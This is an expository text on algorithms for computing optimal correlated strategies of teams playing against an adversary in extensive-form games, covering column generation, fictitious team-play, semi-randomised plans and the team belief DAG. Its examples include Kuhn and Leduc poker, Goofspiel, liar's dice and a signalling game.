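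| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 10,921 | 119 million | about 1.6 million | 72.79 | no |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 457 | 208,849 | about 11,800 | 17.70 | no |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 801 | 641,601 | about 22,600 | 28.36 | no |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 1,443 | 2.1 million | about 27,500 | 75.59 | no |

In Goofspiel, the players bid for prize cards with cards from their own hands. The only chance event is the order of the prize cards, which everybody sees as they turn up, so the game is triangle-free. In liar's dice, each player rolls dice in secret, and in Kuhn and Leduc poker, each player gets a private card. These three games are not triangle-free, whichever player is the adversary.

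The saving is smallest in Kuhn poker, where the only pairs that drop out are those in which both teammates hold the same card or their decisions belong to different courses of betting. For any two different cards that the teammates hold, nine pairs of their information sets are connected, and each of these has 2 × 2 pairs of moves. With r ranks, that makes 36r(r − 1) pairs, plus 16r + 1 that include an empty sequence. The total grows as the square of r, while the number of endings in the tree grows as its cube. With twelve ranks, the correlation plan has 4,945 entries, while a vector with one number per ending would have 17,160. In Goofspiel, the correlation plan is about 10 to 16 times as long as such a vector.

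A polynomial number of pairs can still be very large. In two-player Goofspiel, Farina and Sandholm counted about 3,300 relevant pairs with three ranks, 270,000 with four and 36 million with five. With five ranks, a commercial solver needed roughly 200 gigabytes of memory for a linear program based on the consistency constraints.

Outside triangle-free games, the consistency constraints work better in practice for some games than for others. In a method described in the next section, Farina and colleagues repeatedly searched for the vector with the highest payoff for given weights. They tried the constraints alone first, turning to a slower exact method only when those weren't enough. In Leduc poker with two ranks and two raises, the constraints were enough in 1,346 of 1,364 searches. With four ranks and one raise, they were enough in only 7 of 617.

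### Teams of three or more

With three members, a vector over pairs can leave out information that affects the payoff, because an ending may depend on moves by all three. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) defines a correlation plan for any number of players by using tuples instead of pairs. Each tuple contains one sequence for each player, and every two of these sequences must be relevant to each other. The entry for a tuple is the total probability of the joint plans that prescribe all the moves in it.

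For any fixed number of members, the number of tuples is polynomial in the size of the tree, but it can grow exponentially as the team gets larger. Suppose that chance picks two of 30 teammates, and each of the two chooses between two actions without seeing the other's choice. The tree has only 435 × 4 = 1,740 endings. Each teammate has three sequences, the empty one and one for each action. Any two teammates can be picked together, so all their sequences are relevant to each other. There are therefore 3^30 tuples, about 2 × 10^14, which is more than the team's 2^30 joint plans.

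The consistency constraints extend to tuples by adding over one member's actions while the others' sequences stay fixed. They can then fail even in games without chance moves, because a third member who moves first and shows each of the other two a different part of that move has the same effect on them as chance dealing private cards. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* that when players have different interests, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for two players if there are chance moves, and for three players even without them. Their alternative groups situations by what all the players know in common, and it can handle more than two players without a separate entry for every tuple.

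## Can useful joint plans be generated one at a time?

In twelve-rank Kuhn poker, a team has 2.8 × 10^23 joint plans and needs at most 98 of them, but it doesn't know in advance which ones. Column generation starts with a few plans and adds another only when that plan could raise the team's guaranteed payoff. The method is named for the columns of the linear program, each of which represents a joint plan. Celli and Gatti first used it for teams in extensive-form games. Most later work has sped up its slowest step, finding the team's best reply to a fixed adversary strategy. The twelve-rank game now takes about ten seconds to solve, but the method can still take exponentially long on other games.

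### The loop

Column generation repeats four steps:

1. Solve the linear program for a TMECor using only the joint plans on the current list. The solution gives the best probabilities for those plans and the payoff v that they guarantee.
2. Read off the adversary's strategy y from the same solution.
3. Among all the team's joint plans, find one with the highest payoff against y. Call that payoff b.
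4. If b is greater than v, add the plan to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 takes no extra work. The program has a row for each adversary sequence, so its dual has an unknown for each of those sequences. At the optimum, the values of these unknowns are the probabilities in the adversary's best strategy against a team that can use only the listed plans. Farina and colleagues note that modern solvers already keep track of the dual values.

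The value of the game lies between v and b, because the team can guarantee v by playing the current solution and the adversary can hold the team to b by playing y. A team that runs out of time can stop early and know that it is losing at most b − v. If b equals v, y proves that the current solution is optimal.

The loop must end. Every listed plan earns at most v against y, so a plan that earns more must be new, and the number of joint plans is finite. But this argument shows only that the number of rounds is at most the number of joint plans.

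Ford and Fulkerson suggested column generation for network flows in 1958. Carminati and colleagues describe its use in games as essentially the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003. In that algorithm, each side starts with a few strategies and adds best replies to the other side's strategies. Against a single adversary with perfect recall, only the team needs to add strategies this way, because the adversary's sequences are few enough to include from the start.

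### A run on the signalling game

In the signalling game, the team gets 1 if player 2 guesses the bit and player 3 does not, and −1 otherwise. Celli and Gatti start with an empty list and an adversary who chooses every action with equal probability. The run then goes as follows:

| Plans on the list | Guaranteed payoff v | Player 3's strategy | Best joint plan against it | Its payoff b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
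| none | – | guess at random | tell the truth and believe | 0 |
| truth and belief | −1 | believe every message | lie and invert | 1 |
| truth and belief; lying and inverting | 0 | guess at random | no plan earns more than 0 | 0 |

In the first row, lying and inverting also earns 0, so the solver could have returned either plan. When the team can only tell the truth and believe, player 3 believes too, and the team always loses. Lying and inverting then wins every time, so the loop adds it to the list. With both plans available, the linear program gives each a probability of ½ and guarantees the team 0. No joint plan does better against player 3's random guesses, so the loop stops with two of the 16 plans.

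Player 3 has other optimal strategies in the last row, such as always guessing 0, which also limits both listed plans to a payoff of 0. The loop stops no matter which optimal strategy the solver returns, because no joint plan earns more than 0 against any of them.

A poor first plan would only make the method take longer. If the list began with the plan of always sending 0 and guessing 0, that plan would have probability zero once the two useful plans were added.

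### Finding the best reply

Step 3 is NP-hard, because an adversary with a fixed strategy acts just like chance. Celli and Gatti write it as an integer program and give it to a commercial solver. The program has an unknown r(s) for each sequence s of each team member, with the usual flow constraints. It also has an unknown x(z) for each ending z, which is 1 if the joint plan allows that ending and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises

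Σ w(z) y(z) x(z), over all endings z,

where w(z) is the team's payoff times the chance probability, and y(z) is the probability that the adversary's strategy allows z. For each team member, x(z) can be at most r(s), where s is that member's sequence on the way to z. So x(z) can be 1 only if every member makes all the moves that lead there.

This works only if all the payoffs are positive. If a payoff is negative, the solver could set x(z) to 0 for an ending that the team reaches, and so leave out the loss. Adding the same large enough constant to every payoff makes them all positive without changing which plan is best.

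Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They drop the requirement that the unknowns be whole numbers, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true answer. If any unknown in the solution is fractional, the solver picks one and splits the problem in two, setting that unknown to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. It discards any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. This can take exponential time, but with tight upper bounds the solver can discard most branches early.

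The bounds from Celli and Gatti's program can be loose. If we add 2 to every payoff in the signalling game, so that a win is worth 3 and a loss 1, and player 3 guesses at random, the best joint plan earns 2. Without the whole-number requirement, the solver can set the probability of every message and every guess by player 2 to ½. For each bit, x can then be ½ for all four combinations of message and guess. These four values add up to 2, although only one of the combinations can happen, and the program gives a payoff of 3.

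Celli and Gatti tested the method on random games with three to five players, two actions at every decision and payoffs between 0 and 1. They generated 20 games for each setting and allowed an hour for each. With three players, the method solved games with more than 2,000 endings, far more than the fully direct calculation could handle.

Poker was harder for the same method. In later tests by Youzhi Zhang and colleagues, it took 6.8 seconds on Kuhn poker with four ranks but did not finish within five hours with six ranks, although that game has only 1,560 endings.

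### Fictitious team-play

In their 2018 paper on ex ante coordination and collusion, Farina, Celli and colleagues adapted fictitious play, an older method in which two sides play a game repeatedly and each always chooses a best reply to the average of the other's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium.

To apply this to a team of two, they used an auxiliary game with a separate copy of the tree for each pure plan of player 2. The team picks a copy, which fixes player 2's moves, and player 1 plays against the adversary in that copy. The team can produce any coordinated strategy by picking the copy at random and letting player 1 randomise within it. There are exponentially many copies, but the method uses only those that appear in best replies.

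Finding the best reply still requires solving an integer program, but only player 2's sequences need whole numbers. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, the program has 97 whole-number unknowns, compared with 17,160 in Celli and Gatti's. It is also looser, because for each sequence s of player 2, it limits the payoff earned through s to M × r(s), where M is the team's largest payoff. If r(s) is ½, the limit is M/2, which may be far more than the team could earn through s.

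Fictitious team-play approaches the best strategy but never proves that its current strategy is optimal. It also converges slowly, because every past reply stays in the average. In the signalling game, an average of the two useful plans over an odd number T of rounds cannot weight them equally, so it guarantees at most −1/T. Column generation recalculates all the weights in every round and finds the exact solution as soon as both plans are on the list.

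Farina and colleagues later compared fictitious team-play with Celli and Gatti's column generation. In Kuhn poker with four ranks, column generation found the exact answer in 27 seconds. Fictitious team-play took almost four minutes to get within 50% of the optimal value and 38 minutes to get within 10%, and it did not get within 1% in six hours. With twelve ranks, however, fictitious team-play got within 50% in under five hours, while column generation did not finish in six.

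Youzhi Zhang and colleagues ran fictitious team-play on the four-rank game for 100 hours. The algorithm's error fell to 0.05% of the range of payoffs after 45 minutes, but then fluctuated around 0.1% and never reached 0.04%.

### A tighter integer program

Youzhi Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of letting player 1 randomise, but went back to column generation. Each item on their list consists of a sequence-form strategy for player 1 and a pure plan for every other member. With a team of two, the probability that the pair allows an ending is the product r₁r₂ of the members' sequence probabilities. Products are normally a problem for linear programs, but here r₂ is always 0 or 1. The product ξ is then given exactly by

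0 ≤ ξ ≤ r₂ and 0 ≤ r₁ − ξ ≤ 1 − r₂.

These constraints force ξ to equal r₁ when r₂ is 1 and 0 when r₂ is 0. The payoffs no longer have to be positive.

They then added constraints between the products. For example, if player 1's sequence s₁ can continue with action a or action b, the products for the two continuations must add up to the product for s₁. For a team of two, these are the consistency constraints of the previous section. In the signalling game, the constraints make the four combinations of message and guess add up to 1 instead of 2, which lowers the upper bound from 3 to the correct 2.

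The table shows how long column generation took on three-player Kuhn poker with different programs for finding the best reply. The last two columns describe the runs with the full new program.

| Ranks | Celli and Gatti's program | Program from fictitious team-play | New program without the added constraints | Full new program | Rounds | Items with positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
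| 4 | 6.8 s | 1.2 s | 2.1 s | 0.7 s | 14 | 3 |
| 6 | over 5 h | 12 s | 20 s | 2 s | 36 | 5 |
| 8 | – | 210 s | 497 s | 4 s | 47 | 8 |
| 10 | – | 3,541 s | 10,530 s | 5 s | 45 | 6 |
| 12 | – | over 5 h | over 5 h | 10 s | 52 | 10 |

The added constraints account for most of the gain. Without them, the new program is slower than the one from fictitious team-play. Letting player 1 randomise made almost no difference in three-player Kuhn poker, but it cut the time from 3.8 to 2.6 hours in four-player Kuhn poker with nine ranks. In Leduc poker, a larger game with two rounds of betting, it cut the time from 6,500 to 4,916 seconds with three players and from 165 to 68 seconds in a restricted four-player version. The modest effect makes sense because player 1 always has a pure best reply once the other members' plans and the adversary's strategy are fixed.

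The three-player Leduc game took 1,022 rounds, and its solution used 63 items. The method also works for larger teams, but much more slowly. For five to seven players, the researchers let teammates make a real choice only at their first move.

If player 1 can randomise, there are infinitely many possible items, so the earlier proof that the loop ends no longer applies. Youzhi Zhang and colleagues fix the proof by grouping player 1's randomised strategies by the pure plans they mix. A best reply mixes only plans that do equally well against y, so any other mixture of those plans does just as well. If the list already had an item from the same group, with the same plans for the other members, that item would earn b against y. But listed items earn at most v, so each new item must have a new combination of group and plans for the other members.

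The number of groups is finite but enormous. In Kuhn poker with four ranks, player 1 has 6,561 reduced plans and player 2 has 10,000. The bound is therefore 2^6561 × 10,000, which has nearly 2,000 digits, but the run took 14 rounds.

### Semi-randomised plans

Farina and colleagues arrived at a similar method at about the same time, starting from correlation plans. They define a semi-randomised plan as a vector that satisfies the consistency constraints and sets each of one member's own probabilities to 0 or 1. The other member may randomise.

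A team can play any semi-randomised plan that satisfies the consistency constraints, although it cannot play every vector that satisfies them. For each of player 2's sequences, the constraints make every entry 0 if player 2's probability is 0, and equal to player 1's own probability if it is 1. Each entry is therefore the product of the two players' separate probabilities, which the team can produce by playing independently. Joint plans are also semi-randomised, so mixtures of semi-randomised plans cover every coordinated strategy.

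The integer program for finding the best reply needs whole numbers only for one member's own sequences. Farina and colleagues use it only when the consistency constraints alone are not enough. They also add the suboptimal plans the solver finds along the way.

The initial list comes from repeated play. All the players learn using CFR+, an algorithm designed for single players with perfect recall, and each round adds one joint plan drawn from the teammates' strategies. CFR+ is not guaranteed to find a good team strategy, but it provides useful plans. In Leduc poker with three ranks, a list from 1,000 rounds guaranteed the team 0.087, compared with −2.354 for a list from one round and an optimum of 0.293. In liar's dice with three faces, the longer start cut the total time from over 11 minutes to under two. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, it saved only about a second.

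The experiments had a six-hour limit. These are the times with player 3 as the adversary, usually the hardest case:

| Game | Semi-randomised plans | Celli and Gatti's method | Fictitious team-play, to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 ranks | 0.001 s | 27 s | 38 min |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 17 s | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks, limited information | 0.27 s | 3 min | 9 min |
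| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 1.3 s | 30 min | 2 h |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 1 min 41 s | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 5 min 20 s | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 11 min | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 1 h 30 min | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | over 6 h | over 6 h | over 6 h |

The position of the adversary can matter a great deal. Liar's dice with four faces took only 71 seconds when the adversary moved first.

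### How many semi-randomised plans a team needs

Farina and colleagues also asked how well a team can do if it draws from only a few semi-randomised plans. They solved a single integer program to find the best set of one, two or three plans and the probability of each plan. As we saw, three plans come within 0.0001 of the optimum in Kuhn poker with twelve ranks. The table gives results for other games, again with player 3 as the adversary.

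| Game | One plan | Two plans | Three plans | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 ranks | −0.0417 | – | – | −0.0417 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | – | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0.2716 | 0.2840 | – | 0.2840 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.1840 | 0.2448 | 0.2815 | 0.2926 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |

One or two plans are enough in the first three games. In both versions of Leduc poker, three plans fall about 4 or 5% short of the optimum, and one plan gets less than a third of it when two raises are allowed.

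A short list of plans makes the strategy easier to learn but not necessarily quicker to compute. In Leduc poker with three ranks, finding the best two plans took 5 minutes 38 seconds, while column generation found the unrestricted optimum in 5 minutes 20 seconds.

### Two-sided column generation

In the methods so far, the linear program can change the probability of each item on the list but not the item itself, so it can't adjust how the randomising member plays. In 2022, Brian Zhang and colleagues proposed a two-sided version that removes this limit.

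Suppose a best reply gives player 1 the strategy m₁ and player 2 the strategy m₂. Two-sided column generation stores both. In every later round, the team can combine m₁ with any strategy of player 2, or m₂ with any strategy of player 1. If t numbers the stored pairs, the correlation plan is

ξ(s₁, s₂) = Σ over t of ( m₁ᵗ(s₁) x₂ᵗ(s₂) + x₁ᵗ(s₁) m₂ᵗ(s₂) ).

The stored strategies m are fixed numbers, so the formula contains no products of unknowns. Each unknown x is a sequence-form strategy scaled by the probability that the team uses it. The unknowns satisfy the usual flow constraints, except that their values at the empty sequence sum to 1 across the list.

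The game from *XDO*, where player 2 needs a reply for each of two copies of rock-paper-scissors, shows how much this can help if we add a teammate for player 2 who has nothing to do. Ordinary column generation has to build player 2's random play from the nine pure plans available. The two-sided version stores the teammate's only plan and optimizes over all of player 2's sequence-form strategies, so the first linear program already gives the optimum.

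This makes the linear program larger. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, each stored pair adds 194 unknowns, while a fixed item adds one.

In the journal version of the paper, the two-sided method was more than ten times as fast as the one-sided method with semi-randomised plans on some team games. The runs stopped once the error was within 0.5% of the range of payoffs. The two-sided method can also compute correlated equilibria for players with different interests. In one game between two ride-sharing drivers, it took six minutes, while the one-sided method did not finish in six hours.

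The same experiments included a bridge endgame with three cards left for each player, in which two defenders play against a declarer who also controls the dummy. The two-sided method reached its time limit on this game, but by then it had determined the value to within 0.002. The value was 0.57 tricks. Programs that analyse bridge endgames often assume that everyone can see all the cards, which would give a value of 0.66 here.

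### When the number of rounds explodes

The number of rounds is not guaranteed to be as small in other games as it was in these experiments. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the double oracle algorithm can need exponentially many rounds. For extensive-form games, the result assumes that the algorithm picks the least helpful option whenever several best replies or several equilibria of the restricted game are equally good. For partially observable stochastic games, in which players act on a changing system that they see only in part, the exponential bound holds however the algorithm breaks ties.

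The result for game trees shows what can happen rather than what usually happens, because an ordinary solver isn't designed to choose the worst option. But even in a very simple game, a double oracle can add far more plans than it needs, as it usually did in the rock-paper-scissors example.

The ellipsoid method, used earlier in the proof about games between two teams, can find an optimal strategy for the team with only polynomially many best-reply calculations, so the problem does not inherently require exponentially many rounds. In practice, though, the method is usually much slower than column generation. Computing each best reply is still NP-hard, so even a version of column generation that always finished in a few rounds could not run in polynomial time on every game unless P = NP.

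## Can a coordinator who sees only shared information stand in for the team?

Column generation must solve an NP-hard best-reply problem in every round because the team's coordinator forgets what one member saw when acting for another. Researchers have also tried a coordinator who knows only what all the team members know in common. This coordinator issues a prescription, which gives the member about to move an action for each private situation they may be in. Because this coordinator forgets nothing, methods for single players with perfect recall apply.

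The coordinator, however, has many possible prescriptions to choose from. A poker player who may hold any of 12 cards and has two actions can receive 2^12 = 4,096 of them. The size of the calculation therefore depends mainly on how much private information the teammates have, and much less on how long the game lasts.

### Choosing instructions instead of actions

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed this approach in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* for systems run by several controllers, such as sensor networks and power grids. The controllers have the same objective but different information.

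In the simplest example, two controllers each act once. Both see a common signal, and each also sees a private one. Every signal and action has two possible values. Each controller can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2^4 = 16 strategies, and there are 16^2 = 256 pairs of strategies to compare.

A coordinator who sees only the common signal has less to compare. A prescription gives a controller an action for each value of its private signal, so each controller has four possible prescriptions, which make 16 pairs. Only one value of the common signal will occur, so the coordinator can find the best pair for each value separately, checking 16 + 16 = 32 pairs in total. If the common signal had ten values, there would be 160 pairs to check instead of 16^10, or about a trillion. Without a common signal, the coordinator would have to check as many pairs as there are joint plans.

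The same idea works over many steps. Nobody opposes the controllers, so the coordinator can calculate the probability of every private situation from the common information and the prescriptions issued so far. Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator needs to remember only these probabilities. It can then find the best prescriptions by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. In a game with an adversary, the probabilities also depend on the adversary's unknown strategy, so the team's coordinator tracks only which points of the tree are still possible.

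### How teammates follow a coordinator who isn't there

The coordinator is imaginary and cannot send prescriptions during play. The team members can work them out for themselves:

1. Before the game, the team draws a complete plan for the coordinator, which fixes the prescription for every sequence of shared observations.
2. During the game, each member follows the shared observations and works out which prescription the coordinator would issue next.
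3. The member whose turn it is looks up the action for their own private situation and plays it.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the members can always do this. The first prescription depends only on the common information at the start. The second depends on the common information at that time and on the first prescription, which every member can already calculate. Later prescriptions follow the same pattern. Common information is never lost, so every member can reconstruct the earlier prescriptions.

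Carminati and colleagues (2026) picture the coordinator of two colluding poker players as someone at the table who sees the betting but none of the cards. Suppose the coordinator prescribes "bet with a King, check with anything else", and the player checks. The coordinator and the teammate, who can reconstruct the prescription, now both know that this player has no King. The adversary sees the same check but doesn't know which plan the team drew, so the adversary may learn much less from it.

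### Beliefs

To turn this picture into an algorithm, we need to define exactly what the coordinator may know. Carminati and colleagues assume that all points in an information set lie at the same depth of the tree. They draw a connectivity graph, which links two points at the same depth if some information set of the team contains both of them or a descendant of each. If two points are linked, a team member may have to act, now or later, without knowing which of them play went through, so the coordinator must not distinguish them either.

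A belief is a set of points that such links hold together: every point in the set connects to every other by a chain of links that stays inside the set. The coordinator starts with a belief containing only the root and then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a prescription, with one action for each of the team's information sets that overlap the belief.
2. List the points that play could reach next. Where a team member acts, this is only the point after the prescribed action. Where chance or the adversary acts, it is the points after all their actions.
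3. Keep only the links between points on the list. If the list falls into separate pieces, the coordinator observes which piece play has reached, and that piece is the next belief.

In the signalling game, chance first picks the bit. Player 1 can tell the two resulting points apart, but player 2 won't be able to if player 1 sends the same message from both. The graph therefore links the two points into one belief. The coordinator doesn't know the bit, so it must tell player 1 what to send for each value, which gives four possible prescriptions.

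| Prescription for player 1 | Points that play can reach | Beliefs | Ways to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the true bit | bit 0 with message 0; bit 1 with message 1 | two, with one point each | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| send the wrong bit | bit 1 with message 0; bit 0 with message 1 | two, with one point each | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| always send 0 | either bit with message 0 | one, with two points | 2 |
| always send 1 | either bit with message 1 | one, with two points | 2 |

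If player 1 tells the truth, the two possible points have different messages and no team member will confuse them later, so the points fall into separate beliefs and the coordinator can infer the bit from the message. If player 1 always sends 0, both points are in player 2's information set for message 0, so they stay in the same belief and the coordinator learns nothing about the bit.

In each of these six beliefs, the coordinator tells player 2 to guess 0 or 1. The coordinator therefore has 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 pure plans, matching the 12 distinct payoff rows we found when listing the team's 16 joint plans.

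The coordinator can now play the best strategy by randomising separately at each step. It tells player 1 to send the true bit or the wrong one, each with probability ½. When player 1 sends 0, the coordinator tells player 2 to guess 0 if it asked for the true bit and 1 if it asked for the wrong one. The original coordinator could not do this, but the new one can because it remembers what it told player 1 and has a different belief in each case.

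### The belief game

Carminati and colleagues use these steps to build a new game, the belief game, between two coordinators, one for each side. Each move of the original game becomes three moves in the new one. Each coordinator issues a prescription, and then a third move carries out the action of whoever was due to move. If a side consists of one player with perfect recall, its part of the game stays essentially the same.

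The belief game is a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, and it is equivalent to the original game. Every reduced joint plan corresponds to exactly one pure plan of the coordinator, with the same payoffs. To convert a joint plan into this pure plan, the coordinator prescribes the joint plan's actions at every belief.

The other direction needs more care because the coordinator seems able to prescribe different actions for the same information set in two different beliefs. If a single plan could reach both beliefs, a team member would receive contradictory instructions and not know which to follow.

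Under any one pure plan, all the reachable points of an information set lie in the same belief, so a team member can always tell from their own information set which prescription to follow. Suppose a plan can reach two different beliefs. The plan makes only one choice at each belief, so their histories must have separated when the coordinator observed something, and the points leading to one belief had no links to those leading to the other. If the two beliefs later overlapped the same information set, that set would contain descendants of both groups of points. The graph would then have linked the two groups, which contradicts their separation.

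A Nash equilibrium of the belief game thus gives a TMECor of the original game, and any method for solving two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can find one.

### Merging repeated beliefs

In the belief game, the coordinator's information sets record every past belief and prescription. Much of this history is unnecessary, because the points in the current belief determine everything the team can still do, however the coordinator reached that belief.

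Suppose the players of the signalling game start another round if the bit, the message and both guesses are all 0, and otherwise stop. The coordinator can reach the next round in two ways, by telling player 1 either to send the true bit or always to send 0, followed in either case by a guess of 0. The belief game treats these as separate histories, so it contains twice as many copies of each round as of the one before. If the players can play up to ten rounds, the belief game contains 2^9 = 512 copies of the tenth.

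The team belief DAG, or TB-DAG, contains only one copy of each round. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that several branches may lead to the same point. The TB-DAG has one decision point for each belief, and every history that produces the belief leads there. An algorithm can build the TB-DAG directly from the original tree, without constructing the belief game, by checking whether each belief it finds is already in the graph.

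The constraints on the coordinator's strategy are almost those of the sequence form. Let x(B, a) be the probability that the coordinator's plan reaches belief B and issues prescription a there. Then

Σ x(B, a) = Σ x(B′, a′), for every belief B other than the starting one,

where the left side adds over the prescriptions available at B, and the right side adds over every earlier belief and prescription that can lead to B. At the start, the probabilities add up to 1. In the sequence form, the right side would have only one term. Adding several terms is safe because a single pure plan can reach B in at most one way, so the sum never counts a plan twice.

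These constraints describe all of the team's coordinated strategies, including the links between teammates' choices that separate sequence-form vectors don't capture. We can use them directly in the linear program for two players. They don't make the problem smaller in a game as small as the signalling game, because the coordinator has 17 sequences up to player 2's guess, including the empty one, while the team has 16 joint plans. With up to ten rounds, the team has 16^10 joint plans, but the TB-DAG is only about ten times as large as for one round.

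### Learning on the TB-DAG

A linear program with millions of unknowns can take too much memory, so researchers usually solve large two-player games by repeated play. The standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), places a small learning rule at each of a player's decision points. In every round, each rule sets the probabilities of the actions at its point, and together these probabilities make up the player's strategy. The algorithm then works backwards from the endings to calculate how much each action would have earned if the player had steered towards that point. Each rule gives more weight to actions with higher regret, meaning those that would have earned more than its past choices did. If every rule's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so does the regret of the whole strategy, and the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, as with multiplicative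 weights.

On the TB-DAG, a single learning rule serves all the histories that lead to a belief. This doesn't change the result. In the belief game, the rules at different copies of the same belief would see the same earnings in every round and make the same choices, so one rule can replace them all. Carminati and colleagues show that after T rounds the average strategies are within a constant multiple of

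|H| √(k log b / T)

of an equilibrium. Here |H| is the number of points in the original tree, b is the largest number of actions at any point, and k is the information complexity, which we define below. Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges in the two sides' TB-DAGs. The number of rounds is therefore modest even in hard games, while the size of the graph can be exponential.

### Two earlier routes

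Two groups arrived at similar descriptions of a team's strategies at about the same time. In *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022), Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues adapted the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues, already used for the cooperative card game Hanabi, to teams with an adversary. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) gives a fuller version. The algorithm copies the moves of chance and the adversary from the game tree and replaces each team member's move with a choice of prescription. It requires everyone to know who has moved so far, but adding dummy moves can ensure this in any game where everyone knows how many moves have taken place. The tree with dummy moves has at most on the order of n|H|² points, where n is the number of players. An advantage of the approach is that people can read the prescriptions as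 team conventions.

Zhang and Sandholm's 2022 paper, *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions*, starts from the constraints instead of the coordinator. It gives each point of the game tree an unknown that is 1 if the joint plan allows play to reach that point and 0 otherwise. A tree decomposition sorts these unknowns into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside one group, and the groups containing any given unknown must form a connected part of that tree. By an existing theorem, it is then enough to choose a probability distribution over the valid combinations within each group and make neighbouring groups agree on the unknowns they share. This gives a linear program for the team's exact value.

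Both groups divided the tree into public states. A public state consists of a point and every other point connected to it by a chain of links, regardless of what the team has chosen to do. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, introduced the TB-DAG and replaced public states with the observations described above, which also account for which points the team's own plan has ruled out.

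A coordinator who uses public states can have exponentially more prescriptions than one who uses observations. Suppose a team member goes left or right, and chance then picks one of n branches. Later information sets link the resulting points in a single chain that alternates between left and right, so all the points are in one public state. If the team member goes left, the points on the right become impossible, and the n remaining points are no longer linked. A coordinator who uses observations can then deal with each remaining point separately. If each requires a choice between two actions, that makes 2n prescriptions in total, whereas a coordinator who uses public states has to give instructions for all the points at once and has 2^n prescriptions.

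Zhang and colleagues prove that using observations instead of public states can increase the number of nodes in the graph by a factor of at most 2p, where p is the largest number of points in any belief that the public-state version uses.

### Information complexity

The TB-DAG is large when one public state allows many combinations of private situations and earlier choices. Carminati and colleagues measure this by the information complexity, k.

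To calculate k, we start with the points in a public state. For each point, we make a list of the team's information sets on the path there, including the one at the point itself. We then remove any information set that play must pass through, taking one particular action there, to reach a later one on the list. This leaves at most one information set for each member, the most recent one where that member acted. We combine the lists for all the points in the public state, and k is the length of the longest combined list for any public state of either side.

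In the signalling game, the public state after message 0 contains a point for each bit. The combined list has three information sets, player 1's for bit 0 and bit 1 and player 2's for message 0, so k is 3. If all members of both teams always had the same information, k would be 1.

At any public state, a joint plan either doesn't reach a given information set on the list or chooses one of at most b actions there. With k information sets on the list, there are at most (b + 1)^k combinations, and each determines which points play can reach and what the coordinator prescribes at them. In the signalling game this bound is 3^3 = 27, but the actual number after message 0 is six, because there are three possible beliefs with two prescriptions each.

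Adding up over all the public states gives a bound on the whole graph. The TB-DAG for each side has at most

|H| (b + 1)^(k+1) edges.

The corresponding bound for the belief game is b^(d(2k+1)) points, where d is the depth of the original tree. At each of the d levels, each coordinator has at most b^k prescriptions, and the step that follows has at most b outcomes, so each level can multiply the size by b^(2k+1). Carminati and colleagues construct games whose belief games have at least b^(2k(d−4)) points, so the size can in fact grow exponentially with depth. Merging repeated beliefs removes the depth from the exponent.

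### What the bounds mean for poker

In three-player Kuhn poker with r ranks, k is 2r because, at a given stage of the betting, each of the two teammates may hold any of r cards, and each card gives a different most recent information set. Players have two actions at each decision, so an extra rank multiplies (b + 1)^(k+1) by 3² = 9, while it multiplies the number of joint plans by 90.

Zhang and Sandholm give a tighter bound for games like poker, where chance deals private information at the start and every later action is public. At each public state, for each card the player about to act might hold, the plan either rules out reaching that state or assigns one of two actions, which makes three possibilities. For each card the teammate might hold, the plan either allows the state or rules it out, which makes two. With r ranks, there are at most 3^r × 2^r = 6^r combinations per public state,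 or about 2.2 billion with twelve ranks.

So the coordinator slows the exponential growth that comes from adding cards but doesn't stop it. It does remove the exponential growth that comes from longer betting. If the rules allowed more rounds of raising, the number of joint plans would grow exponentially, while k would stay at 2r and the bound would grow only in proportion to the size of the tree.

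The bound grows with b, so it is large for games with many bet sizes. If players remember all their team's past actions and when they happened, as in poker, the algorithm can reduce the bound by replacing a choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices. For example, a choice among eight bet sizes becomes three choices, each between two halves of the remaining list. This leaves k unchanged and reduces the bound to the order of 3^k |H| log A, where A is the number of different actions in the game.

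These bounds are still far too large to be practical for real poker. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so k is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652. Carminati and colleagues point out that this is tiny compared with the number of possible histories, which exceeds 10^160 even in a two-player version. But k is an exponent in the bounds, and 3^2652 has more than 1,200 digits.

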